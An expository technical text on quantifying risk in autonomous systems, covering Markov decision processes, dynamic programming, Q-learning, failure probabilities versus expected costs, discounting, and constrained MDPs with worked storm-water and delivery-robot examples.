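# Measuring the risk of autonomous systems as a probability or an expected cost

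## Markov decision processes, expected cost and dynamic programming

An autonomous system, such as a warehouse robot, a driverless car on a motorway or a set of valves that open and close with the rain, chooses its own actions over time. The outcome of each action depends partly on chance, so nobody can know beforehand what a run will cost or whether it will end in harm. Engineers therefore use a model to compute the risk as a number, usually either the probability of a harmful event or the expected total of a cost that grows with the harm. Both numbers average over all possible outcomes, and the literature calls them risk-neutral. Smith and Chapman (2021) explain in *On Exponential Utility and Conditional Value-at-Risk as Risk-Averse Performance Criteria* that an expected cost does not depend on how widely the outcomes spread around their mean.

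Most of these numbers are based on a Markov decision process (MDP), a model with states, actions, and transition probabilities that depend only on the current state and action. *Risk-averse autonomous systems* (Wang and Chapman, 2021), a survey of how several fields measure and control risk, illustrates the model with a city's storm-water network.

### Two tanks and a valve

A storm-water network collects rain in pipes, tanks and ponds, and automatic valves control the flow between them. When the tanks fill up, the excess runs into a combined sewer, which carries household sewage and rainwater in one pipe. If too much water enters the sewer, untreated sewage spills into a nearby river or lake. Older cities such as Toronto and San Francisco still have combined sewers.

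Chapman, Fauß and Smith (2021), in *On Optimizing the Conditional Value-at-Risk of a Maximum Cost*, wrote down a version small enough to compute with: two tanks and one valve between them. The state x is the pair of water levels. The action u is the position of the valve, any number from 0 (closed) to 1 (open). The disturbance w is the runoff that reaches the tanks, which nobody controls; its distribution has a mean of 12.2 cubic feet per second, a figure that comes from a simulated storm. The horizon N is the number of steps that count, here 20 steps of three minutes, or one hour. A single equation moves the system forward:

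x(t+1) = f(x(t), u(t), w(t)), for t = 0, 1, …, N−1.

The function f tracks the water level in each tank, which changes over a step by the inflow minus the outflow, divided by the tank's surface area and multiplied by the length of the step. Suppose that both tanks stand at 3 feet. Tank 1 is then at the height of its outlet to the combined sewer, while tank 2 has room for another foot of water. With average runoff and the valve shut, the calculated levels three minutes later are about 3.07 and 3.19 feet. With the valve fully open, they are about 3.06 and 3.24 feet. Opening the valve slows the spill from tank 1 but uses up room in tank 2, so whether it is the better choice depends on future rain.

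Chapman and colleagues assume that the runoff in each step is independent of the runoff in every other step. This makes the system an MDP, because the probability of reaching a given next state is the probability of the runoff values that lead there from the current levels and valve position, regardless of earlier levels. The assumption does not hold in real storms, where a downpour at noon makes one at three minutes past noon more likely. The usual fix is to include recent rainfall in the state, which restores the Markov property but makes the model larger.

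A policy is a rule for choosing the system's action based on what the system has observed. A general policy may use the whole history of states and actions. A Markov policy uses only the current state and the time. For example, it might specify opening the valve halfway at minute 30 if the levels are 3 and 3.5 feet. Under a randomised policy, the action is chosen by chance, so the system might open the valve with probability 0.7.

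What remains is to say what counts as bad. The cumulative cost Z is the sum of the costs incurred at each step of a run, plus a terminal cost g for the state in which the run ends:

Z = c(x(0), u(0)) + c(x(1), u(1)) + … + c(x(N−1), u(N−1)) + g(x(N)).

If c is the volume that exceeds the tanks' capacity during a step, Z is the total overflow. For the treatment of blood cancer, Wang and Chapman suggest using the drug dose as the cost of each step and the distance between the patient's blood counts and their healthy range as the terminal cost. These choices are judgements, and others are possible. Chapman and colleagues score their two tanks by the highest level reached, reasoning that the depth of a flood depends on the peak, not the sum. Whatever the choice, Z is random, and its distribution depends on the initial state and the policy.

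### Working backwards from the end

The standard risk-neutral problem is to find the policy that makes E[Z], the expectation of the cumulative cost, as small as possible. Trying every policy is hopeless. With 100 states, 2 actions and 20 steps, a Markov policy has to settle 2,000 separate choices, and so there are 2 to the power of 2,000 such policies. Dynamic programming avoids the search by computing a value function backwards in time. Write V(t, x) for the smallest expected cost from time t to the end, given that the system is in state x. Then

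V(N, x) = g(x), and

V(t, x) = the minimum over u of c(x, u) + E[V(t+1, f(x, u, w))], for t = N−1, …, 1, 0.

The expectation is over the disturbance w. The total cost of an action is its immediate cost plus the average value of the next state, and the best action minimises this total. V(0, x) is the minimum of E[Z] from the initial state x, and the minimising actions recorded during the computation form an optimal policy. For the example with 100 states, this takes 4,000 evaluations.

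In a simple example, a tank is either low or high, and two steps remain. Opening a release valve for a step costs 2, keeping it shut costs nothing, and a tank that is high at the end costs 10. A high tank stays high with probability 0.8 if the valve is shut and 0.2 if it is open. A low tank becomes high with probability 0.2 if the valve is shut and 0.05 if it is open.

The calculation starts with the last decision. If the tank is high, keeping the valve shut costs 0.8 × 10 = 8 on average and opening it costs 2 + 0.2 × 10 = 4, so the controller should open it. If the tank is low, keeping the valve shut costs 2 and opening it costs 2.5, so it should stay shut. The lower costs, 4 for a high tank and 2 for a low one, are then used to evaluate the decision one step earlier. From a high tank, keeping the valve shut costs 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 2 = 3.6, and opening it costs 2 + 0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × 2 = 4.4.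 The best plan for a high tank is therefore to wait one step and then open the valve if the tank is still high. Because the best action for the same state differs between the two steps, a policy for a finite horizon has to depend on the time as well as the state.

The controller can ignore how the tank reached its current state for two reasons. First, the expectation of a sum is the sum of the expectations, so past costs add the same constant to every option and do not affect their ranking. Second, the disturbances are independent, so given the current state, the past carries no further information about the future. Wang and Chapman combine these points in the statement that, under a Markov policy, the expected remaining cost depends only on the current state.

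With a different objective, the current levels may not be enough to choose the best action. For example, a controller that must keep the month's total overflow below a legal limit has to take into account how much has already overflowed, because the same levels require different actions when the allowance is nearly used up. The state can include this running total, but that requires more computation.

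The recursion requires that expectations exist and minima are attained. It helps, for example, if the costs are continuous and bounded below, the dynamics are continuous, and the set of actions is closed and bounded. These conditions are mild, but the recursion also requires knowing f and the distribution of w, which is harder in practice. The number of states can also be an obstacle. If a program records each tank's level as one of 100 heights, two tanks have 10,000 states and ten tanks have 10^20. Chapman (2022) notes in the lecture slides *Risk-Averse Semi-Autonomous Systems* that dynamic programming typically cannot handle high-dimensional states unless one approximates the value function or the policy, and that fitting such approximations may take a lot of data.

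### Learning the values without a model

Q-learning drops the requirement to know the model. It learns the value of each action in each state from sampled transitions. Wang and Chapman trace its classical form to the research of Christopher Watkins in 1989 and 1992. In the usual setting the states and actions are finite in number, the run has no fixed end, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 shrinks the weight of later costs. Q(x, u) stands for the expected discounted cost of taking action u in state x and acting optimally ever after. The learner begins with arbitrary numbers. Each time it takes u in x, pays the cost c and finds itself in a new state x′, it corrects one entry of its table:

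Q(x, u) ← Q(x, u) + α [c + γ · (the minimum over u′ of Q(x′, u′)) − Q(x, u)].

The step size α, also between 0 and 1, sets how far a single sample moves the estimate. Suppose the table gives 5 for keeping the valve shut when the tank is high. The learner keeps it shut, incurs no cost, and reaches a state whose best action has the value 2. With γ = 0.9 and α = 0.1, the entry becomes 5 + 0.1 × (0 + 1.8 − 5) = 4.68. The bracket is the difference between a new estimate, based on what just happened, and the old one. The new estimate is computed much as in the backward recursion, but from a single sampled successor instead of an average over all of them, so the averaging happens over repeated updates.

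With bounded costs, the table converges to the true values with probability 1 if two conditions hold. First, the step sizes for each entry must shrink slowly enough that their sum is infinite, but fast enough that the sum of their squares is finite, as with 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. Second, the learner must visit every state-action pair infinitely often, because each update changes only the entry for the pair that has just occurred, so the entry for an action the learner never tries keeps its initial value.

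This second condition is awkward for a system that can do damage. Taken literally, it requires the learner to keep taking harmful actions, such as opening the wrong valve during a flood. In a simulator this only uses computing time, but the result is only as accurate as the simulator. On real equipment, the learner has to cause the harm in order to measure it. The guarantee also holds only in the limit of infinitely many samples, so it doesn't bound the error after the number of samples a real project can collect. Wang and Chapman give the example of a leukaemia patient, from whom doctors cannot collect thousands of blood samples.

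### Three fields with one model

Stochastic control uses a known model, consisting of f and the distribution of the disturbances, to derive a policy, usually by some form of dynamic programming, and prove that it is optimal. Reinforcement learning, which includes Q-learning, uses samples when the model is missing or too complicated to write down. Formal verification, which grew out of checking computer programs, establishes whether the model meets a precisely worded requirement. One example from Wang and Chapman is the requirement that, until the second storm of the month, the probability of discharging more than a given volume into the combined sewer is below 0.05.

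The fields overlap, since verification researchers use dynamic programming and control theorists learn from data, but their methods fail in different ways. A proof about the tanks holds only for the equations and runoff distribution it assumes, so it doesn't apply to a storm outside that distribution. How well a learned policy works depends on whether the samples included the rare events that matter.

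### Three summaries of one distribution

Each of these methods must reduce the distribution of Z to a single number. Wang and Chapman group the ways of doing this into three overlapping paradigms. Risk-neutral measures use the average outcome, worst-case measures use the most harmful one, and risk-averse measures use other features of the distribution that reflect a wish to reduce harm.

A valve policy might spill nothing in 90% of storms, 50 cubic metres in 9% and 550 cubic metres in 1%. The mean spill is 0.09 × 50 + 0.01 × 550 = 10 cubic metres, and the worst case is 550. Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), a risk-averse measure, is the average cost in a stated worst fraction of cases. For the worst tenth of storms, it is 100 cubic metres. A second policy that spills exactly 10 cubic metres in every storm scores 10 on all three measures. A risk-neutral planner, who minimises the mean, has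 no reason to prefer either policy, but a planner who minimises the worst case or the CVaR would choose the second.

Suppose next that better forecasting halves the chance of the great spill, and that no other spill occurs in its place. The mean falls to 7.25 and the average over the worst tenth to 72.5. The worst case is still 550, because worst-case analysis uses no probabilities. It sets bounds on the disturbances and assumes an adversary picks the most damaging values within them. Wang and Chapman say the approach has been very successful in aerospace, and consider it suitable where engineers know the bounds well, the bounds do not change unexpectedly, and the resulting policy is not too cautious to use.

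Worst-case analysis is a poor fit for rain. In *Risk-Sensitive Safety Analysis and Control for Trustworthy Autonomy*, Chapman (2020) applied a worst-case method to a model of two real ponds in Lenexa, Kansas, to find the initial water levels from which the system was certain to avoid an overflow for four hours. With a small constant runoff of 2 cubic feet per second into each pond, the results helped to compare designs. With the site's standard runoff profiles, based on a two-year rainfall event, no initial level guaranteed safety unless the ponds were very large, and taxpayers would be unlikely to fund ponds of that size. This result may well be correct, but it doesn't help an engineer choose among the designs the town can afford.

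The paradigms overlap. CVaR becomes the mean when its worst fraction is widened to include all cases. The label "risk-neutral" also depends on how the cost is defined. If the planner squares the size of each spill before averaging, the steady policy scores 100 and the erratic one 3,250, and the computation is still an expectation. Wang and Chapman would class this as risk-averse because it is an expected utility of the original cost. A mean can therefore account for severity if the cost has been defined to include it.

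The probability of a harmful event is also a risk-neutral measure, because it is the expectation of an indicator, a quantity equal to 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it does not. However, policies with the same expected cost can have different probabilities of harm. Both valve policies spill 10 cubic metres on average, but the probability of any spill is 10% under the erratic policy and 100% under the steady one.

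## Harm as an event and harm as an accumulated cost

The two valve policies have equal expected costs but different probabilities of harm because the expected cost is the average of the cumulative cost Z, while the probability of harm is the average of an indicator that equals 1 if the harmful event occurs and 0 otherwise. If the event has probability p, the indicator's expectation is 1 × p + 0 × (1 − p) = p.

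Both measures are therefore expectations of a function of the whole run. In *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) express safety limits for a humanoid robot and a small drone as limits on such an expectation. If the function adds up costs over the steps, the limit applies to the expected cumulative cost. If the function is 1 when the robot stays in a safe set at every step and 0 otherwise, the limit applies to the probability of a safe run. They note that the two kinds of limit are not equivalent.

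The difference also affects computation. Dynamic programming works on the accumulated cost Z because a sum splits into current and future costs. An indicator of failure over the whole run is harder to split, since a run that looks safe at step 20 may already have failed at step 3.

### One charge for one failure

In *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints* (2005), Geibel and Wysotzki separate the risk of an accident from the ordinary objective. They consider a chemical plant that may explode if its temperature or pressure passes a threshold. The ordinary objective is the plant's yield, and they think it inappropriate to combine yield and the cost of an explosion in one number when human lives are at stake. A large penalty would steer the controller away from explosions, but the operator still wouldn't know how probable one was.

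They therefore define risk separately. Let Φ be the set of error states, the states that count as harmful to enter. The risk of a state x under a given policy is the probability that a run from x ever enters Φ:

ρ(x) = P(x(t) is in Φ for some t, given x(0) = x).

An error state ends the run. The model may also have harmless terminal states, such as a goal. The risk is 1 from an error state and 0 from a harmless terminal state. From any other state, the risk depends on the policy.

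Their Proposition 4.1 turns this probability into an expected cumulative cost. The construction adds one artificial state, η, which no run can leave. A run that reaches a terminal state moves to η at the next step. The move from an error state to η costs 1, and every other move costs 0. A run that fails therefore pays exactly 1, because it goes straight to η and never returns, and a run that doesn't fail pays nothing. Writing r(t) for the cost at step t, the total r(0) + r(1) + … is either 0 or 1, so its expectation is the probability that it equals 1:

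E[r(0) + r(1) + r(2) + …] = ρ(x).

The cost applies when a run leaves the error state, so that runs starting in an error state are also counted. Such a run never enters an error state from outside, so applying the cost on entry would give it a total cost of 0, although its risk is 1.

Suppose a robot is crossing a room. At each step it collides with probability 0.1, reaches the door with probability 0.3, and otherwise keeps crossing. Its risk ρ, the probability that it eventually collides, satisfies ρ = 0.1 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.6 × ρ, which gives ρ = 0.25. This is the equation for an expected cost where a collision has cost 1 and everything else has cost 0. Methods for expected costs therefore also work for failure probabilities, and Geibel and Wysotzki use this to build a version of Q-learning that limits the risk. For hybrid systems, a product of indicators leads to a similar recursion.

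The identity depends on each run incurring a cost at most once and on a late cost counting as much as an early one.

### Counting violations

Many systems keep operating after a violation. A tank that overflows, for example, may remain in service and overflow again. For such systems, *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) distinguishes a limit on the expected number of steps in unsafe states, usually with discounting, from a limit on the probability that at least one step is unsafe.

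Leave discounting aside for the moment, and let K be the number of unsafe steps in a run. An expected count of 0.1 may mean one unsafe step with probability 0.1, or 100 unsafe steps with probability 0.001. The general relation is

E[K] = P(K ≥ 1) × (the average number of unsafe steps in runs that have any).

The second factor is at least 1, so the expected count is never below the probability of a violation. The two are equal only if no run has more than one unsafe step, which the artificial state guarantees. As Wachi and colleagues explain, a limit on the probability is hard to handle directly, and in 2015 Ono and colleagues used this inequality to replace that limit with a limit on a sum.

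Limiting the expected number of violations instead of their probability is safe but can rule out acceptable policies. Suppose the rule is that at most 1% of runs may contain a violation. A planner who keeps the expected count below 0.01 will obey the rule, but will also reject a policy that has 100 unsafe steps in one run out of 1,000 and none in the others. That policy's expected count is 0.1, ten times the limit, yet only 0.1% of its runs contain a violation. The gap between the expected count and the probability is widest when violations cluster. An overflow that lasts an hour counts as 20 unsafe steps in a model with three-minute steps and as 60 in a model with one-minute steps, though it is one event in both.

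*Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* (2019) replaces the requirement of staying safe throughout a run with a requirement on the probability of being safe at each step, averaged over all steps. This condition is necessary for safety throughout but not sufficient. Over 100 steps, an average of 99% means one expected unsafe step per run. One run in 100 could be unsafe at every step, or every run could have exactly one unsafe step, so the probability of a violation can be anywhere from 1% to 100%. Guaranteeing a probability of at most 1% through the average alone would require an average of at least 99.99%.

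An event can also be defined by an accumulated cost. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of an electric car whose total energy use must not exceed its battery's charge before it reaches a charging station, and distinguishes limits on the expected total from limits on the probability that the total passes a threshold. Markov's inequality connects the two. If costs are never negative, the probability that the total Z reaches a level z is at most E[Z]/z. The bound on the number of unsafe steps is the case z = 1. For the erratic valve policy, whose mean spill is 10 cubic metres, the bound on the probability of a 550-cubic-metre spill is 1.8%, and the true probability is 1%. For a spill of at least 50 cubic metres, the bound is 20% and the true probability is 10%. An expected cost therefore gives only an upper limit on the probability of rare large harms.

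A failure probability ignores anything that happens after the first failure. When Geibel and Wysotzki control a feed tank, they add no further cost once a run has broken a limit, because later violations do not change the probability of having broken it. A controller that minimises an ordinary cost under a limit on the failure probability can therefore behave strangely. *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control* (2026) reports that such controllers may break the constraint on purpose because failing lowers their cost. In one simulated environment, runs that broke the constraint cost 0.96 on average and runs that kept it cost 16.38. The overall mean was 9.84, which implies that about 42% of the runs were unsafe. The paper's alternative is to minimise the cost of safe runs only. Under that objective, unsafe runs cost 6.85 on average, so failing lowered the cost by much less, but the share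 of unsafe runs, calculated the same way, was still about 39%.

### The effect of discounting

Q-learning usually multiplies a cost t steps ahead by γ to the power t. When the cost is a fixed charge for failure, the total therefore depends on when the failure happens. With γ = 0.99, a crash at step 10 counts as 0.90 of a crash, one at step 100 as 0.37, and one at step 500 as less than 0.01. A policy that only delays an inevitable crash from step 10 to step 100 looks much safer by this measure.

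Geibel and Wysotzki call the result the discounted risk and note that it never exceeds the true risk. They introduce it because their learning method may oscillate when it discounts the return but not the risk. They suggest learning with the discounted risk but checking the true risk against the limit, which requires two risk estimates for every state.

The discounted risk is the probability of a different event, namely that the system fails before a hypothetical run of random length stops. *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* uses the fact that a discounted sum equals the expectation of an ordinary sum over such a run. At γ = 0.99, the run has a 1% chance of stopping after each step, so it lasts 100 steps on average, whatever the length of the real task.

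Discounting makes a safety limit too permissive. With γ = 0.99, a limit of 0.01 on the discounted risk permits a policy that crashes at step 100 with probability 0.027. If the system operates for N steps, the true probability of a violation can be as large as the discounted count divided by γ to the power N, which is 2.7 times the count for 100 steps and about 23,000 times for 1,000 steps. Limiting the expected count therefore guarantees the intended bound on the probability of a violation only if the count is undiscounted or the planner divides the limit by this factor. Mestres and colleagues likewise show that a cumulative limit can imply a probabilistic one if the designer chooses the cost appropriately.

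### The need for a horizon

Suppose that a valve controller that hasn't yet caused a flood has a probability of 0.001 of causing one in each step. This probability is its hazard. The probability of at least one flood in n steps is 1 − 0.999^n. The figures below are for this controller and one with a tenth of the hazard, with steps of three minutes.

| Operating time | Steps | Hazard of 0.001 per step | Hazard of 0.0001 per step |
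|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 20 | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| 1 day | 480 | 38% | 4.7% |
| 50 hours | 1,000 | 63% | 9.5% |
| 30 days | 14,400 | over 99.99% | 76% |

A 2% probability of failure could describe the first controller over an hour, but it would be badly misleading for a month. Keeping the probability below 1% for 30 days would require a hazard of at most about seven in ten million per step. Assuming a constant hazard is a simplification, since real floods come with storms, but a varying hazard still accumulates.

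Geibel and Wysotzki define risk as the probability of ever entering an error state, with no time horizon. That is reasonable for the robot crossing the room, which eventually collides or reaches the door. But if a storm-water system runs indefinitely, both controllers in the table will eventually cause a flood with probability 1, so the measure is the same for both although one is ten times safer at every step. Discounting restores the ranking, with discounted risks of about 9% and 1% at γ = 0.99, but these figures depend as much on γ as on the controllers.

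Fixing the horizon makes a probability of harm easier to interpret. *Computing Optimal Joint Chance Constrained Control Policies* (2023), for example, requires the state to remain in a safe set for N steps with at least a stated probability. A method may also use a fixed horizon for computational reasons. *Reinforcement Learning of Risk-Constrained Policies in Markov Decision Processes* (Brázdil, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2020) defines risk as the probability of ever reaching a failure state, but its planner searches only a fixed number of steps ahead and assigns no further risk to a run that reaches the end of the search without failing. The planner therefore underestimates the risk for a system that continues beyond that point.

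### Whether a failure probability is risk-neutral

Wang and Chapman class failure probabilities as risk-neutral because they are expectations. Their table of risk-neutral approaches includes Geibel's papers as Q-learning for constrained MDPs, but their table of risk-averse model-free methods also includes them, as Q-learning under a chance constraint, which requires the probability of a violation to be at most a given number. They also consider a planner risk-averse if it prefers a low average cost under a probabilistic constraint. The double entry leaves the meaning of "risk-neutral" unclear, though it is not an outright contradiction because their paradigms overlap.

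A failure probability can be called "risk-neutral" on mathematical grounds, because it is an average that ordinary expected-cost methods can compute and it has no built-in aversion to variability. Geibel and Wysotzki stress that their risk is unrelated to the variance of the return or its worst outcomes. In their grid-world experiment, an agent moves between squares, some of which are error states. A policy that headed for the error states as fast as possible had no higher variance than one that headed for the goals as fast as possible, and every policy had the same worst case. A planner who disliked only variance or bad worst cases would therefore have had no reason to avoid the error states.

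A planner that limits the failure probability will accept a higher average cost to stay within the limit, which is what people usually mean by caution. Geibel and Wysotzki write that their limit on the risk reflects the agent's "risk-averseness". Brázdil and colleagues use "risk-averse" for any policy whose failure probability is within the given limit.

A formal argument also supports this side. Requiring that a spill exceed 100 cubic metres in at most 5% of storms is the same as requiring that its 95% quantile, the volume it stays within in 95% of storms, be at most 100 cubic metres. Wang and Chapman class a preference for a lower quantile as risk-averse. The same requirement would then be risk-neutral when written as a probability and risk-averse when written as a quantile.

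Neither label accurately describes the planner's attitude to harm in general. Brázdil and colleagues work through an example with a limit of 0.6, so a policy that fails more often than not can be risk-averse in their usage. A planner who minimises a probability can even end up choosing a gamble. Suppose one policy spills 110 cubic metres in every storm, and another spills nothing in half of all storms and 1,000 cubic metres in the other half. The second has the lower probability of exceeding 100 cubic metres, so a planner who minimises that probability will choose it, although its mean spill is 500 cubic metres and its outcomes vary far more.

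The term "risk-neutral" is confusing unless we say which quantity it applies to. The failure probability is risk-neutral in the sense that it is the mean of an indicator, which is 1 if failure occurs and 0 otherwise. That mean determines the indicator's whole distribution, so a planner who considers only whether failure occurs has no further spread to be neutral or averse about. Attitudes to risk matter for the cost behind the event, such as the volume of a spill. A planner who adds a limit on the failure probability to an expected-cost problem may be risk-averse about that cost, depending on where she sets the threshold for failure and how strict the limit is.

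## Limits on expected cost: constrained Markov decision processes

The standard model for a planner who minimises one cost while limiting others is the constrained MDP. Altman (1999), in *Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, set out the theory. A constrained MDP has the same states, actions and transition probabilities as an ordinary MDP, but each step incurs several costs. The planner looks for a policy that solves

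minimise E[Z0] subject to E[Z1] ≤ d1, …, E[Zk] ≤ dk.

Z0 is the cumulative cost to minimise, such as travel time. Z1 to Zk are the cumulative costs to limit, such as the number of collisions, and d1 to dk are the fixed limits. Wang and Chapman describe a more general problem in which the objective and the limits may use any numerical summary of a cost. In a constrained MDP both use expectations, so the model is risk-neutral. It can still limit the probability of failure, because the artificial state of Geibel and Wysotzki turns that probability into an expected cost. A later section covers methods designed for failure limits over a planning horizon.

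### Occupancy measures

Ordinary dynamic programming chooses the action in each state separately. A limit on an expected total makes these choices depend on each other, since a risk taken in one state leaves less of the allowance for the others. Altman therefore chooses for all states at once by solving a linear program, in which the objective and every constraint are weighted sums of the unknowns.

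The unknowns are the values m(x, u) of the occupancy measure, the expected number of times per run that the system is in state x and takes action u. These numbers are enough to compute an expected cost, as the two-step tank from the first section shows. The best plan for a high tank was to wait one step and then open the valve if the tank was still high. Under this plan, the pair "high, shut" occurs once per run at the first step. At the second step, "high, open" occurs 0.8 times per run on average and "low, shut" 0.2 times. Opening the valve costs 2, which contributes 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 to the expected cost. The tank ends high with probability 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.2, which contributes 0.2 × 10 = 2. The total is 3.6, as in the backward recursion.

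For a system whose runs always end, the linear program is

minimise the sum of c0(x, u) m(x, u) over all pairs (x, u), subject to

- the sum of ci(x, u) m(x, u) over all pairs ≤ di, for each limit i;
- the sum of m(x, u) over u = s(x) + the sum of P(x | x′, u′) m(x′, u′) over all pairs (x′, u′), for each state x in which the run continues;
- m(x, u) ≥ 0.

Here s(x) is the probability that a run starts in x. The second constraint balances the visits, since the system can be in x only if it started there or arrived from the previous state. Discounting multiplies the arrivals by γ. *A Provably-Efficient Model-Free Algorithm for Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Wei, Liu and Ying, 2021) uses a version for a fixed number of steps, with separate occupancies for each step. In that version, the earlier example with 100 states, 2 actions and 20 steps would have 4,000 unknowns, which modern software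 can handle easily.

A solution m gives a policy that, in state x, takes action u with probability m(x, u) divided by the sum of m over all actions in x. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020), a blog post that explains much of this theory, proves that this policy has the same occupancies as the original policy, even if the original used the whole history. The planner can therefore ignore the past without doing worse, but the policy may choose between actions at random.

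### Two routes for a robot

Suppose a delivery robot comes to a fork once per run. The short route takes 4 minutes and has a collision probability of 0.05. The long route takes 10 minutes and has a collision probability of 0.01. The operator wants the lowest average time with a collision probability of at most 0.02. For simplicity, a collision does not change the travel time.

Let q be the occupancy of the pair "fork, short". Every run passes the fork once, so the occupancy of "fork, long" is 1 − q, and the linear program is

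minimise 4q + 10(1 − q) = 10 − 6q

subject to 0.05q + 0.01(1 − q) = 0.01 + 0.04q ≤ 0.02, with q between 0 and 1.

The average time falls as q rises, so the best policy uses the largest q within the limit, which is 0.25. It takes the short route in a quarter of runs, chosen at random, and averages 8.5 minutes with a collision probability of exactly 0.02. Only one of the two deterministic policies, always taking the long route, meets the limit. It averages 10 minutes, so randomising saves 1.5 minutes per run on average.

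Policies may need to randomise because of the geometry of linear programs, which have an optimal solution at a corner of the set of permitted values. Without limits on cost, each corner corresponds to a deterministic policy. A limit can cut off the best corner and create a new one between two deterministic policies, as it does here at q = 0.25. *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* shows that with M limits, some optimal policy uses at most M more actions than a deterministic policy. With one limit, a robot with thousands of states would have to randomise in at most one of them, between two actions.

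### The price of a collision

Many designers replace the limit with a penalty. They charge a fixed number of minutes, λ, for each collision and minimise the total, which is an ordinary MDP with a single cost. To compare the two approaches, we can write down the Lagrangian, which adds λ times the excess over the limit to the objective:

L(q, λ) = 10 − 6q + λ(0.01 + 0.04q − 0.02) = 10 − 0.01λ + (0.04λ − 6)q.

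The number λ, which cannot be negative, is called a Lagrange multiplier. For a fixed λ, the Lagrangian is a straight line in q, so its minimum is at q = 0 or q = 1 unless the line is flat. It is flat when 0.04λ = 6, or λ = 150. Both routes then give the same value of the Lagrangian, because the long route takes 6 more minutes and prevents 0.04 collisions on average, which is 150 minutes per collision prevented.

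| Rule | Share of runs on the short route | Average time | Collision probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty below 150 minutes | 100% | 4 minutes | 0.05 |
| Penalty of exactly 150 minutes | anything from 0 to 100% | 4 to 10 minutes | 0.01 to 0.05 |
| Penalty above 150 minutes | 0% | 10 minutes | 0.01 |
| Limit of 0.02 | 25% | 8.5 minutes | 0.02 |

Raising the penalty from 149 to 151 minutes lowers the collision probability from two and a half times the limit to half of it. At exactly 150 minutes, the best policy within the limit ties with always taking the short route, so solving the penalised problem doesn't single it out. The tie would also occur at 150 minutes if the limit were 0.03 or 0.04, so a designer who knew the correct penalty still wouldn't know how often to take the short route. But the operator can use the penalty to calculate how much time a looser limit would save. Raising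 the limit from 0.02 to 0.03 would save 0.01 × 150 = 1.5 minutes per run.

A penalty works better when some deterministic policy happens to suit the limit. Suppose a third route has a collision probability of 0.02 and takes 7 minutes. Any penalty between 100 and 300 minutes then selects it. But if the third route takes 9 minutes, no penalty selects it, even though an operator who refuses to randomise would want it. The short route has the lowest total of travel time and expected penalty when the penalty is below 150 minutes, and the long route has the lowest total when it is above 150.

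Large problems have many deterministic policies, so the jumps between them are often smaller than in this example. The designer still has to find the right penalty, usually by trial and error, because its effect depends on transition probabilities that she may not know. *How to Learn from Risk* (Schmidt, Rietsch and colleagues, 2022) describes this problem in simulated driving, where the car is overcautious if the penalty is too high and takes too many risks if it is too low. Their method adjusts the penalty during training, as do the learning algorithms covered in the next section.

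### The duality gap

For any λ, the smallest value of the Lagrangian is a lower bound on the best average time within the limit, since the penalty is never positive for a policy that obeys the limit. In the route example, the bound is 4 + 0.03λ up to λ = 150, where it reaches its highest value of 8.5, and 10 − 0.01λ after that. The duality gap is the difference between the constrained optimum and the highest lower bound. Here it is 8.5 − 8.5 = 0. If the operator allows only deterministic policies, the constrained optimum is 10 minutes and the highest bound is still 8.5, so the gap is 1.5 minutes.

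Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019) prove in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* that the duality gap is zero for discounted problems with continuous states and actions if the reward or cost per step is bounded and some policy meets every limit with a margin (Slater's condition). The long route satisfies this condition with a margin of 0.01. Altman shows in *Constrained Markov decision processes with total cost criteria* that there is also no gap between the corresponding linear programs for total costs, under suitable conditions.

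The proof by Paternain and colleagues uses occupancy measures. Any weighted average of two policies' occupancy measures is the occupancy measure of some third policy, whose expected costs are the same weighted average of theirs. The achievable expected costs therefore include those between the costs of the deterministic policies, which removes the duality gap that would otherwise exist.

The theorem covers all randomised policies, which is a larger set than a neural network can represent. Paternain and colleagues bound the resulting gap by a quantity proportional to the network's approximation error divided by 1 − γ, so at γ = 0.99 the error is multiplied by 100. They also concede that most networks in use output only the mean of a distribution over actions, and sometimes its variance. Such a network can't represent a policy that steers a robot left around an obstacle in a quarter of runs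 and right in the rest, because a single bell curve that covers both directions also covers steering into the obstacle.

The result can also fail if the transition probabilities are uncertain. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives an example in which a transition probability may lie anywhere in a range and the duality gap is not zero. The gap disappears when the range shrinks to a single value.

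Even with a zero gap, knowing the best multiplier doesn't necessarily give the best policy. Paternain and colleagues call the limited and penalised problems equivalent in the sense that both trace the same trade-offs between objectives. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021), written by the same four researchers two years later, qualifies this with an example. An agent must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much of the rest as possible in a third place between them. From the middle it can go to either region, and from a region it can stay or return to the middle. Choosing each of the two available actions with probability one half solves the problem, but no fixed set of rewards for being in each place reliably produces this behaviour. If one region has a higher reward, the best policy neglects the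 other in the long run. If their rewards are equal, dividing the time between them is no better than visiting only one.

### The average over runs

In the quarter of runs when the robot randomly picks the short route, the people near it face a collision probability of 5%, two and a half times the limit. In the other runs they face 1%. The 2% that the operator has certified is the average over all runs, and it describes these people's risk only before they know which route the robot will take.

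*On constrained Markov decision processes* (1996) raises the related objection that, for some systems with limits on the expected frequencies of states and actions, the only optimal policy violates Bellman's principle of optimality. Under this principle, the rest of an optimal plan is optimal from whatever state the plan reaches. The route example has the same problem, because if a planner applied the 2% limit again after the robot had chosen the short route, the robot would have to turn back.

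*Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* argues that randomised decisions are hard to justify to customers and regulators, because they raise questions of accountability, reproducibility and explainability. Recording the random numbers makes a decision reproducible, but an injured pedestrian would still have no explanation of why the robot took the riskier route that day. However, ruling out randomisation makes the problem computationally harder. The same post proves that deciding whether any deterministic policy satisfies the limits is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every large instance in a reasonable time.

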